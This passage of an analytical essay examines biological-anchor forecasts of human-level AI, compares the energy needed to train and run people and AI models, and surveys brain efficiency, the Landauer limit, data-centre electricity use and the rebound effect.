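Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her report, has figures from chess that show why the two sides find it hard to agree. He compares Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the necessary computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. By 1995 standards, hardware contributed far more. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks much more important, because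 the old programs can't reach that level however much computation they get. Nobody has reached human-level AI with old methods, so the second comparison seems closer to what a forecaster needs. This favours Kosoy, though Xu's account could still be right about the timing.

In at least one case, matching a biological resource did give about the right date for an invention. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), collected data on the power of engines relative to their weight and found that people first flew aeroplanes at around the time engines caught up with bird muscle. This happened even though inventors still didn't understand how birds soared or steered, and aeroplanes used energy far less efficiently than birds. He concludes that the Wright brothers' experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

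Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and would like to see a survey of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Physics also explains why power relative to weight matters for flight, whether or not the flyer flaps, but we have no comparable theory of how much computation a mind needs. Even for flight, a forecaster had to pick the right measure. Total power would have been a useless guide, since steam engines far more powerful than any bird had existed for two centuries.

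### Anchors as upper bounds

Cotra's defenders often say that critics misunderstand the anchors' purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful. He reasons that training a brain-sized network by brute force is one way to get transformative AI, so by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will have done it or found a cheaper way. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra expected her figures for about 2025 to be too optimistic, because data and testing might hold AI up even if the computation was affordable. She expected her figures for about 2075 to be too pessimistic, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different method by then.

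An upper bound answers much of the 20-watt objection, because it assumes only that engineers can eventually do at least as well as nature, not that machines use computation as brains do. That assumption is safer for evolution, which had no foresight, than for a single brain. But even Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for evolution isn't a strict bound, because it counts only animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in.

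Kosoy also objects that if matching the brain's computation gives an upper bound, Moravec's estimate should have been one, yet supercomputers passed it in 2008 without matching human intelligence. The bound has to include the computation for training the system as well as running it, and Cotra gives most weight to estimates that assume the neural networks of 2020 would keep improving as they grew to the size of a brain.

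Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. That now looks wrong, or at least much too pessimistic. Today's best models are far more capable than GPT-4 and still descend from the same kind of network. But developers have changed how they train and run these models, so nobody has tested the exact design he described.

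He also faces an objection about consistency. If Cotra's anchors give no information about when AI will arrive, he can't use them to say that it will arrive sooner than she thought. His fictional opponents press him on this, and he concedes that they have a point. He replies that the anchors are very weak evidence about dates, and that he expects AI sooner than Cotra did for other reasons.

### The forecasts in late 2026

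Cotra's forecast of 2052 now looks too late. Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that she had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and that most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AI hasn't yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, which is Cotra's standard for transformative AI, but it can already do many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

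Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, drawing on John Crox's comparison of her forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on the price of computation and on how much companies would spend, even though her spending forecast seemed strange in 2020. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency instead about tripled each year, a 200% gain. Together with faster growth in computation, this meant that effective computation, the amount available adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

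Cotra had relied on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that matching a 2012 image-recognition program took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a harder and less well-defined goal, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Later research found that progress looks much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have plenty of room to improve.

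The effect of this correction is easy to see with a simplified calculation. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If effective computation grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches Cotra's estimates in these years:

| Estimate | FLOP | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 10^24 | 2022 | 2021 |
| Short horizon | 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon, genome | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
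| Long horizon | 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later than those in the 3.6-fold column, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. The likely slowdown in spending growth also makes the later dates in the last column doubtful, since no company can multiply its budget every year until 2037. Crox's more careful calculation also gives about 2030. He put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development and originally gave 2043.

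Cotra may not simply have been unlucky with one input, because her method also left something out. It forecast training costs, but in 2024 developers added another way to turn computation into ability when they began to let models do much more computing before they answer. This was the nearest thing to the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Alexander thinks it was too small to count, and he may be right. He comes close to calling Cotra's method sound, arguing that progress has been smooth and measurable, as she bet it would be.

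The record also supports Yudkowsky more than Alexander allows. The worst error was in the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to graph, and it was in the direction he predicted. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one FLOP of training in 2026 achieved as much as about 700 FLOP did in 2020. That is slightly more than the 600-fold gap between Frontier and the brain in computation per joule. So the relation between computation and ability has been about as unstable as the one between energy and computation, and a forecaster who treated either as fixed would have been badly wrong. However, researchers could measure the change in algorithms and include it in the model, although Cotra didn't have good measurements in 2020.

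Her stated uncertainty should have covered an error like this, but it mostly didn't. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. In a critique that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that this was because the model treated rates such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values, when they should have been ranges that could change over time.

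A forecast can also be about right without a good method behind it. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt joked that people always predict human-level AI in thirty years, which became known as Platt's law, and Yudkowsky suspects that Cotra's 32 years came from the same habit. Past forecasts do follow this pattern, but loosely. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Karnofsky's reply, fitted a line to them and found that it didn't match Platt's law well. The match improved when he removed every prediction later than 2100, which left a median forecast of 25 years away. Karnofsky answers that "a few decades" was a good guess for most of the last few decades, and he thinks Moravec deserves credit for predicting AI in 2010 to 2020 when most people thought it was nowhere close. That is a fair defence of Moravec's date, but it gives little support to his calculation about the retina, because somebody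 following Platt's law in 1988 would have said 2018.

The corrected model has a similar problem, because Crox got 2030 after seeing five years of data, when many people already expected AI at about that date. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the anchors are right. The data came from AI companies and had nothing to do with brains. So far, events have clearly ruled out only the childhood estimate, which developers passed in about 2021. Alexander thinks the short-horizon estimate has failed too, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds but isn't yet human-level. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2030, that won't show whether the brain was a good guide, because at the recent rate of growth, estimates that differ by a factor of a million give dates only six years apart.

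## Does a person take more or less energy to train and run than an AI system?

We can compare how much energy people and machines use, even though we can't predict from the brain's 20 watts when machines will match people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, when an interviewer asked him about AI's electricity use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*. He counted 20 years of life and the food a person eats in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

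Altman complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses for "one inference query" (Business Today, 2026). He wanted to compare the energy that a trained model and a trained person each use to answer a question, and thought AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

Sam Altman may well be right that a trained AI system needs no more energy than a person to answer a question. In 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in about 12 seconds. Somebody who spends ten minutes writing a reply uses about 17 watt-hours, roughly fifty times as much as the query. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, it predates GPT-5, and long tasks take far more computing than short questions. A person's body uses 800 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day, which equals about 2,350 average queries,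 so an AI system would use less only if it could do the same day's work with less energy than that.

The remark drew a lot of criticism. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho, who did not want technology equated with human beings. Kritik Bakis' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) calls the comparison a common and calculated position in the AI industry, and notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar one a week earlier.

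These objections are mostly moral, but there is also a practical one. People eat and raise children whether or not a chatbot answers their questions, so when an AI system takes over a task, the energy it uses is added to what people already use. Altman's comparison can show whether a person or an AI system is more efficient, but not whether using AI saves energy.

### What counts as training a person?

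At 100 watts, a person uses 17.5 megawatt-hours (17,500 kilowatt-hours) in twenty years, or about 175,000 hours. This is slightly too high, because small children use less. The brain alone uses 3.5 megawatt-hours.

But food takes much more energy to produce than it contains. The American food system accounts for about 15% of the country's energy use, or roughly 1,500 watts per person, not counting the sunlight that falls on the crops. If we also count heating, transport, schools and everything else, the figure rises to about 10,000 watts, an American's full share of national energy use.

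The most widely quoted estimate for training GPT-3, a 2020 model, is 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Developers seldom publish such figures for newer models. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 310,000 megawatt-hours for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, and the largest models since then have probably taken more. The last two columns show how many people would together use as much energy in their first 20 years as it took to train each model.

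| What we count for the person | Watts | Megawatt-hours in 20 years | People per GPT-3 | People per Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 3.5 | 370 | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 100 | 17.5 | 73 | 18,000 |
| Supplying the food | 1,500 | 260 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Full American share | 10,000 | 1,750 | 0.7 | 180 |

GPT-3 took less energy to train than an American if we count everything the American uses, but far more if we count only food or the brain. Grok 4 took more by every measure in the table. The bottom two rows understate AI's relative energy use, because they count primary energy for the person but only electricity for the model. If all the electricity came from coal, Grok 4 would have taken as much energy to train as more than 500 Americans. If we count a person's schools and roads, we should also count the chip factories, failed experiments and engineers' offices for the model.

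These figures compare one model with one person, but millions of people can use copies of the same trained model. If 100 million people shared Grok 4, the energy used to train it would come to 3.1 kilowatt-hours per person, about what a human body uses in 31 hours. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week hasn't gained the equivalent of a trained adult.

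It would be better to compare the energy used per hour of work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the 17.5 megawatt-hours of food come to 0.22 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. To match that, Grok 4 would have to do 1.4 billion hours' worth of human work before it was replaced. If its useful life is a year, this is the work of 700,000 full-time employees. If we count a person's full share of American energy use instead of just food, the figure falls to 7,000. A popular model could plausibly pass either threshold, but we don't have good measurements of how much human work these models replace.

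### Who should pay for evolution?

Counting the energy used during human evolution, as Altman does, makes the figure for a person much larger. If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years and used 100 watts each, they used about 2.6 trillion megawatt-hours in total. That is 16 years of the world's present energy supply, or more than eight million times the estimate for Grok 4. Divided among the people alive today, it is about 320 megawatt-hours each. Counting our animal ancestors would add far more.

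But AI models needed those people too, because they couldn't have learned to write without billions of pages of human writing, whether or not they think as people do. Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for renting AI chips, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that training a model on the internet partly distils human minds. Distillation means training one neural network to reproduce the outputs of others.

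If we count the energy used over the whole human past toward people and not toward models, AI seems to use very little energy by comparison. If we count it toward both, we add the same large number to each side, and the difference between them again depends on childhood and training. We could also divide it between them, but there is no correct way to do so, just as there is no correct way to divide a sheep's feed between its wool and its meat. Altman counted it only toward people, which is the hardest choice to defend.

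We can also compare the energy that people and AI systems use to learn from the same amount of text. Cannell estimates that people think at about 10 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. That makes about 10 billion tokens in 30 years, and he puts GPT-3's training text at about 50 such lifetimes. GPT-3's training therefore took 26 megawatt-hours per lifetime of text, the same as a body uses in 30 years. The match is a coincidence, and it makes GPT-3 look more efficient at learning than it was, because GPT-3 understood much less after 50 lifetimes of text than most people do after one.

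Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI. That is clearly true of one brain and one large model, but the model learns far more facts, in more languages, than any one person could.

### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan's equation for the power that a superintelligence would need depends mostly on f, the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains. They got their value of 2.7 × 10^13 from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail:

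- simulating 10 million neurons took 270,000 watts, and more than eight hours for each second of brain activity
- a whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 million watts
- a human brain has 1,000 times as many as a mouse's, so it would take 2.7 billion watts
- 2.7 billion ÷ 12 watts = 225 million
- eight hours is 28,800 seconds, and 225 million × 28,800 = about 6.5 × 10^12

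This is a quarter of the value in the paper, because Stiefel and Coggan give 900 million at the fourth step where their own inputs give 225 million. Even with this correction, a superintelligent machine that had to outdo a single brain threefold would still need 2.3 × 10^14 watts, about 12 times the power the world uses.

The bigger problem is that f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain, not the energy needed to think. If you estimated a pocket calculator's power use by working out the power needed to simulate every electron in its chip, your answer would be far too high. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but doubt that simplified neurons could ever do as much computation. They write that leaving out the biological detail might cut the energy needed by a factor of 1,000, which would reduce the problem without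 solving it.

That saving brings the corrected figure for the single-brain version down to 2.3 × 10^11 watts, about a fifth of American generating capacity, which nearly solves its energy problem. The eight-billion-brain version would remain impossible, but it assumes that a superintelligence has to do all of humanity's thinking at once, including the thinking people do while driving, stacking shelves or watching television.

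In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg had criticised an earlier argument of this kind by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss claimed that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts, a trillion times the power he assumed for the brain, and that closing the gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years. Sandberg points out that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three, which alone cuts the wait to 63 years. He also calculates that Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations per second for the brain, more than most researchers do. He writes that picking a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

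The same criticism applies to the Blue Brain figures. They imply that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP per second, which is 400 million times Cotra's central estimate. Sandberg gives an example of how much detail might be unnecessary. A standard model of a neuron's electrical currents takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may still reproduce the behaviour that matters.

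The abilities of current AI are stronger evidence against the equation than any of these estimates. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, a computer would need 7.7 × 10^13 joules, or about 21,000 megawatt-hours, for one second of human thought. Training GPT-3 took less than a tenth of that energy, yet the model could write passable essays, and today's models can do far more.

Stiefel and Coggan ruled out some of this evidence in advance. They held that writing text or solving a maze doesn't show human-level intelligence, and that even building a footpath takes more computing than any AI system of 2023 could perform. They could still say that no machine has outdone all of humanity. But if no new success counts as real intelligence, the argument depends on a definition of intelligence rather than on energy.

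Chiel, Coggan and colleagues later repeated the equation's result in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026), but used it mainly to argue for studying brains. They recommend chips that communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do, and have fewer connections between distant parts. This seems a better use of the comparison, because the brain's low power use shows how much room engineers have to improve efficiency.

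### Shulman's machine workforce

Carl Shulman starts from the same efficient brain and reaches the opposite conclusion. If evolution could produce human-level thought on 20 watts, he argues, then physics allows it, and engineers should eventually be able to match it. He then asks how many such minds the available energy could run:

1. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere.
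2. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would give about a million watts for each person on Earth.
3. A million watts ÷ 20 = 50,000 brain-equivalents per person, or 10,000 robots that use as much power as a human body.
4. A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, the wage of a skilled American professional, that is $876,000 worth of labour.
5. 50,000 × $876,000 = about $44 billion a year for each person (Shulman rounds it up to 50).

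Energy from the rest of the solar system could multiply this by up to two billion.

The second step is very ambitious. Today's solar panels would have to cover about 40% of the Earth's surface to supply that much electricity, but land makes up only 29%. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that black panels supplying 10^16 watts would warm the planet by nearly 2°C. Shulman accepts that waste heat sets the limit on energy use on Earth, and he intends his figure as roughly the most the planet could sustain.

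His conclusion would hold with less energy, though. The world already uses about 2,300 watts per person, enough to run 115 brain-equivalents each if machines were as efficient as brains. The crucial premise is that efficiency, which machines haven't reached. Shulman considers Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, roughly comparable to a brain in computation, but it draws about 700 watts. At that rate, his million watts would run about 1,400 brain-equivalents rather than 50,000.

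The brain proves that intelligence can run on 20 watts, but engineers may not get there soon, or by any method they now know. After more than a century, aircraft still haven't matched birds for efficiency. The dollar figure is based on a wage of $100 an hour, which nobody would pay if there were 50,000 expert workers for every person. The calculation is therefore an estimate of how much labour there might be and doesn't measure how much richer it would make people.

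Computers have already multiplied the amount of arithmetic we can do by billions without making us billions of times richer. Shulman argues that this is because extra arithmetic was worth less and less while people still had to do everything else. He expects this to change as machines take on a larger share of all tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts.

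### The Landauer limit

How far machines could go beyond the brain depends partly on physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information. A bit is either 0 or 1, and erasing it sets it to 0 whichever it was, so two possible states of the machine become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states shrink, so the surroundings have to gain some, which they do by taking in heat. The minimum is:

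E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin:

- 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit
- 20 watts ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules = about 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Sandberg's figure for the energy, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, is less than half the correct value, so his limit for the brain is more than twice what it should be.

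Adding two 64-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases 64 bits, which takes at least 2 × 10^-19 joules. Frontier uses about 60 million times that for each FLOP. Running a computer somewhere naturally cold, such as deep space, would lower the minimum, but refrigerating it wouldn't save energy overall, because the refrigerator would use up whatever the computer saved. In principle, a reversible computer, which computes without discarding information, could avoid most of this minimum energy use, although it would still have to erase its errors.

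### How close is the brain to the limit?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal. Cannell rejects this estimate and, in *Brain Efficiency*, puts the brain within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

Much of this gap comes from what each side counts as one step of computation. Sandberg cites a model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information per spike. By that count, the brain erases 10^11 bits a second, and its 20 watts are about 70 billion times the minimum needed to erase that many bits. If we instead count one bit for each of 10^15 synaptic signals a second, the ratio falls to about seven million.

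Cannell thinks each signal does much more than that. He treats it as multiplying two numbers to about 8-bit precision with an analogue device, which represents a number by an amount of charge. He calculates that the device needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach that precision despite random noise. At the brain's voltage, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for all the synapses together. He estimates a similar amount for sending signals along the brain's wiring. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, so by his estimates the brain has little room to be more efficient.

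*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply on the same forum, grants for the sake of argument that such a device may be the best anyone can build, but argues that thermodynamics doesn't rule out a better one. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using about 1/19,000 of the energy in Cannell's figure. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which can't recover the energy they use, and conceded that he should have said so more carefully.

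Four critics won a prize for checking Cannell's work. One entry described an ordinary coaxial cable that could carry signals using less than a hundredth of the energy Cannell had given as a theoretical minimum. The organiser had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's views to give a talk on them, but was "much more skeptical" after the contest, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

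Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also disagree with Cannell about the fundamental limit. Jess Riedel thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to come anywhere near it (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

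Cannell's case is stronger if the question is how well evolution did with the materials it had. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be nearly as thin as physics allows, although thinner ones would save space and energy. Sandberg notes that if neurons fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain does. Cannell also explains well why chips do worse. A brain stores its memory in the synapses that do the computing, while a graphics chip has to fetch the strength of every connection from separate memory. For a network the size of a brain running at 100 steps a second, he calculates that this fetching alone would take 300,000 watts. Companies can reduce the energy used per copy by running many copies of a model at once.

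Cannell cares about the limit because it affects how suddenly AI could improve. If brains are nearly as efficient as any practical computer can be, engineers will have made most of the possible hardware gains by the time they match one. If brains are a million times less efficient than that limit, machines could keep getting more efficient for decades after matching them, or make the same gains much sooner if AI did the engineering.

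A machine can outdo people without being energy-efficient. A jet uses more energy than a bird but carries hundreds of passengers, and a data centre can be much larger than a brain. Suppose an AI system as capable as a human expert drew 10,000 watts, 500 times as much as a brain. Running eight billion of them would take four times the energy the world now uses, but a million would need only 10 billion watts, less than 1% of American generating capacity.

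## Does AI's own energy use follow the historical pattern?

Most of the electricity AI uses goes to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. Their use had grown by 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as electricity use in general. In 2025 it grew by 17%, to 485 terawatt-hours, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

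Most of this isn't AI. The market research company Gartner (2026) expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with 31% of that, or about 175, going to servers built for AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* gives the rest of the forecast. Conventional servers use about 195 terawatt-hours, hardly more than the year before, and cooling uses another 195. If we split the cooling in proportion to the servers, AI's total comes to about 267 terawatt-hours:

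- that is about 0.9% of the world's electricity
- it is 0.96 exajoules, or 0.16% of the world's total energy supply, and at most about three times that if we allow for losses in power stations
- it averages 30 billion watts, or a little under 4 watts per person, compared with 2,300 watts for everything people use

The United States is further along. Its data centres use an estimated 256 terawatt-hours a year, or 6% of the country's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. That is 86 watts per American, nearly as much power as a person needs from food, but less than 1% of the 10,000 watts an American uses in total.

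These estimates are rough. Gartner's figure for 2025 is 447 terawatt-hours, 8% below the IEA's. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* explains that some analysts start from installed capacity and assume how much of the time companies use it, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. The choice of method matters a lot for AI. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 billion watts, including cooling and other equipment, but Gartner's figures for that year imply average use of only about 17 billion. Companies had bought many of those chips too recently to use them all year, and chips don't always run at full power.

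### The largest training runs

The power needed to train the largest models has grown much faster than data centres' total use. Epoch AI found that it has historically grown 2.2-fold a year, and that the largest runs now draw more than 100 million watts. Three trends produce this rate:

- the computation in a training run has grown four- to fivefold a year
- the leading AI chips have done about 40% more computation per joule each year
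- runs have become 26% to 50% longer each year, which spreads the computation over more time

The growth in power equals the growth in computation divided by both the growth in energy efficiency and the growth in run length. With mid-range values, that is 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year. Longer runs reduce the power but not the energy, so the energy used in a run has grown faster, by about 4.5 ÷ 1.4, or 3.2-fold a year.

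Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year from now on, because developers don't want to wait many months for a result while their methods are improving quickly. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, power will have to grow faster, by up to 2.9-fold a year. The largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 billion watts. Epoch AI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much, and notes that developers might respond to the limit on run length by using less computation.

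The growth since 2018 has probably come mainly from buying more chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, with budgets growing two- to threefold a year. Data centres show the same pattern. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing has doubled every seven. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, a ratio of 1.43, which is close to the 40% improvement in chips.

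Training power appears to have grown more slowly in the most recent data, though. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and finds that the record power draw has risen about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020. That is about 1.6-fold a year, whereas growth of 2.2-fold a year would have raised it more than a hundredfold. Growth may have slowed as developers moved computing to other uses, or the database may be missing the largest runs because companies now publish so little about them. Epoch AI also estimates that training accounts for only about a third of AI's power demand, with experiments and inference each taking about another third.

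### Efficiency, and why price is a poor guide to it

The energy needed for a given result depends on the energy per computation and the number of computations. Better chips have cut the energy per computation by a factor of 1.4 a year. Better algorithms have cut the number of computations by a factor of about three a year, if we go by the research on training that overturned Cotra's forecast. Together, these reduce the energy per result by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The IEA estimates that the energy finished models use per task has fallen even faster, at least tenfold a year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy.

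Prices have fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. They also found that the price of electricity fell 54 times more slowly in the century up to 1973.

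It is tempting to read this as a 13-fold annual fall in energy use, but electricity makes up only a small part of what AI costs. Consider Colossus 2, the data centre in Tennessee that SpaceX owns. It cost $35.8 billion and its computers draw 946 million watts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- the equipment costs $35.8 billion ÷ 5 = about $7.2 billion a year
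- the computers use 946,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 8.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.66 billion

Electricity, including an allowance for cooling, is therefore about a tenth of the total cost. If the equipment cost half as much, the total would fall by about 45% without saving any energy.

Profit margins also affect prices. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else sells. A commenter on their article says that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some prices may instead be lower than the cost of providing the service.

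The choice of what to price matters even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly fall that range from threefold to thousandfold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. On average, the prices fell by about half each year, much less than 13-fold, presumably because many buyers don't use the cheapest model that would do. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the number of tokens they used rose faster than the price per token fell.

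This last result probably holds for energy too, at least in part. The IEA says that making videos, reasoning and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than generating simple text. So the energy used for each kind of task could fall tenfold without the average task using any less, if people keep switching to harder tasks.

### The rebound effect

Suppose that an AI company handles a billion tasks a day at 1 watt-hour each. A year later, each task takes a tenth of the energy, but people ask for thirty times as many:

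- before: 1 billion tasks × 1 watt-hour = 1 billion watt-hours
- after: 30 billion tasks × 0.1 watt-hours = 3 billion watt-hours

Total energy use has tripled, even though efficiency improved tenfold. Something similar happened in 2025, when AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than the year before, according to the IEA. If energy per task fell tenfold, they must have done the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks. The number of active users only tripled, so either each user asked for a lot more or for harder things, or developers spent more of the electricity on training.

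The rebound effect is a rise in the use of a resource because greater efficiency made it cheaper to use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, in *The Coal Question*. He thought better engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal run out sooner, though people hoped they would make it last longer. In his best example, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, but their total coal use rose tenfold. They must have been making more than thirty times as much iron.

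The numbers are very similar to those for AI, but they don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency. In the example above, perhaps people would have asked for fifteen times as many tasks anyway, because the models had become more useful. In that case, efficiency only doubled that number. Without it, the company would have used 15 billion watt-hours instead of 3 billion, so efficiency saved energy even though total use rose. The same doubt applies to Scotland, where railways and shipyards would have wanted more iron at almost any price.

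Coal was also a large part of the cost of iron, so saving coal made iron much cheaper. Saving electricity alone would make AI only slightly cheaper. The rebound for AI has to come mainly from cheaper computing, which better chips and algorithms provide along with the energy savings. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies Jevons's argument this way and concludes that people spend more on intelligence when it gets cheaper. That is plausible, but more spending doesn't necessarily mean more energy use.

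*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) tries to separate the causes with an economic model of the United States. It multiplies the amount of AI computation by the energy per computation, and lets demand depend on prices and incomes. Changing how strongly people respond to prices changed electricity use by no more than 5%, while changing how strongly they respond to income changed it by between −56% and +146%. The small effect of prices doesn't rule out a large rebound, because those runs kept energy per computation fixed and so didn't test what happens when efficiency makes AI cheaper. In another run, efficiency doubled every 2.34 years, and electricity demand fell to levels that the paper calls implausibly low. Real chips have improved slightly faster than that while demand has soared. The model probably leaves out the main reason for the growth, which is that AI can do things it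 couldn't do a few years ago.

### Does more energy mean better AI?

A country's energy supply does not determine how good its AI is. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but is not well ahead in AI. Its data centres use only 74.4 terawatt-hours a year, less than a third of the American figure, according to an estimate reported by E&E News.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the number and size of the cooling units on the roofs, and its computing capacity from Huawei's chip sales. The table compares the site with Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2. One H100-equivalent is the computing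 capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers, million watts | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| Computing, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| H100-equivalents per million watts | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, though Cottier and Bye's range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents would allow anything from 3% to 13%. Less efficient chips account for a factor of 2.5 in the gap, and lower power use accounts for the other factor of 5.6. Horinger isn't short of electricity, so the difference in power doesn't show that energy is holding it back. Its four buildings with heavy cooling could support 286 million watts, but one of them isn't running yet, and Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty.

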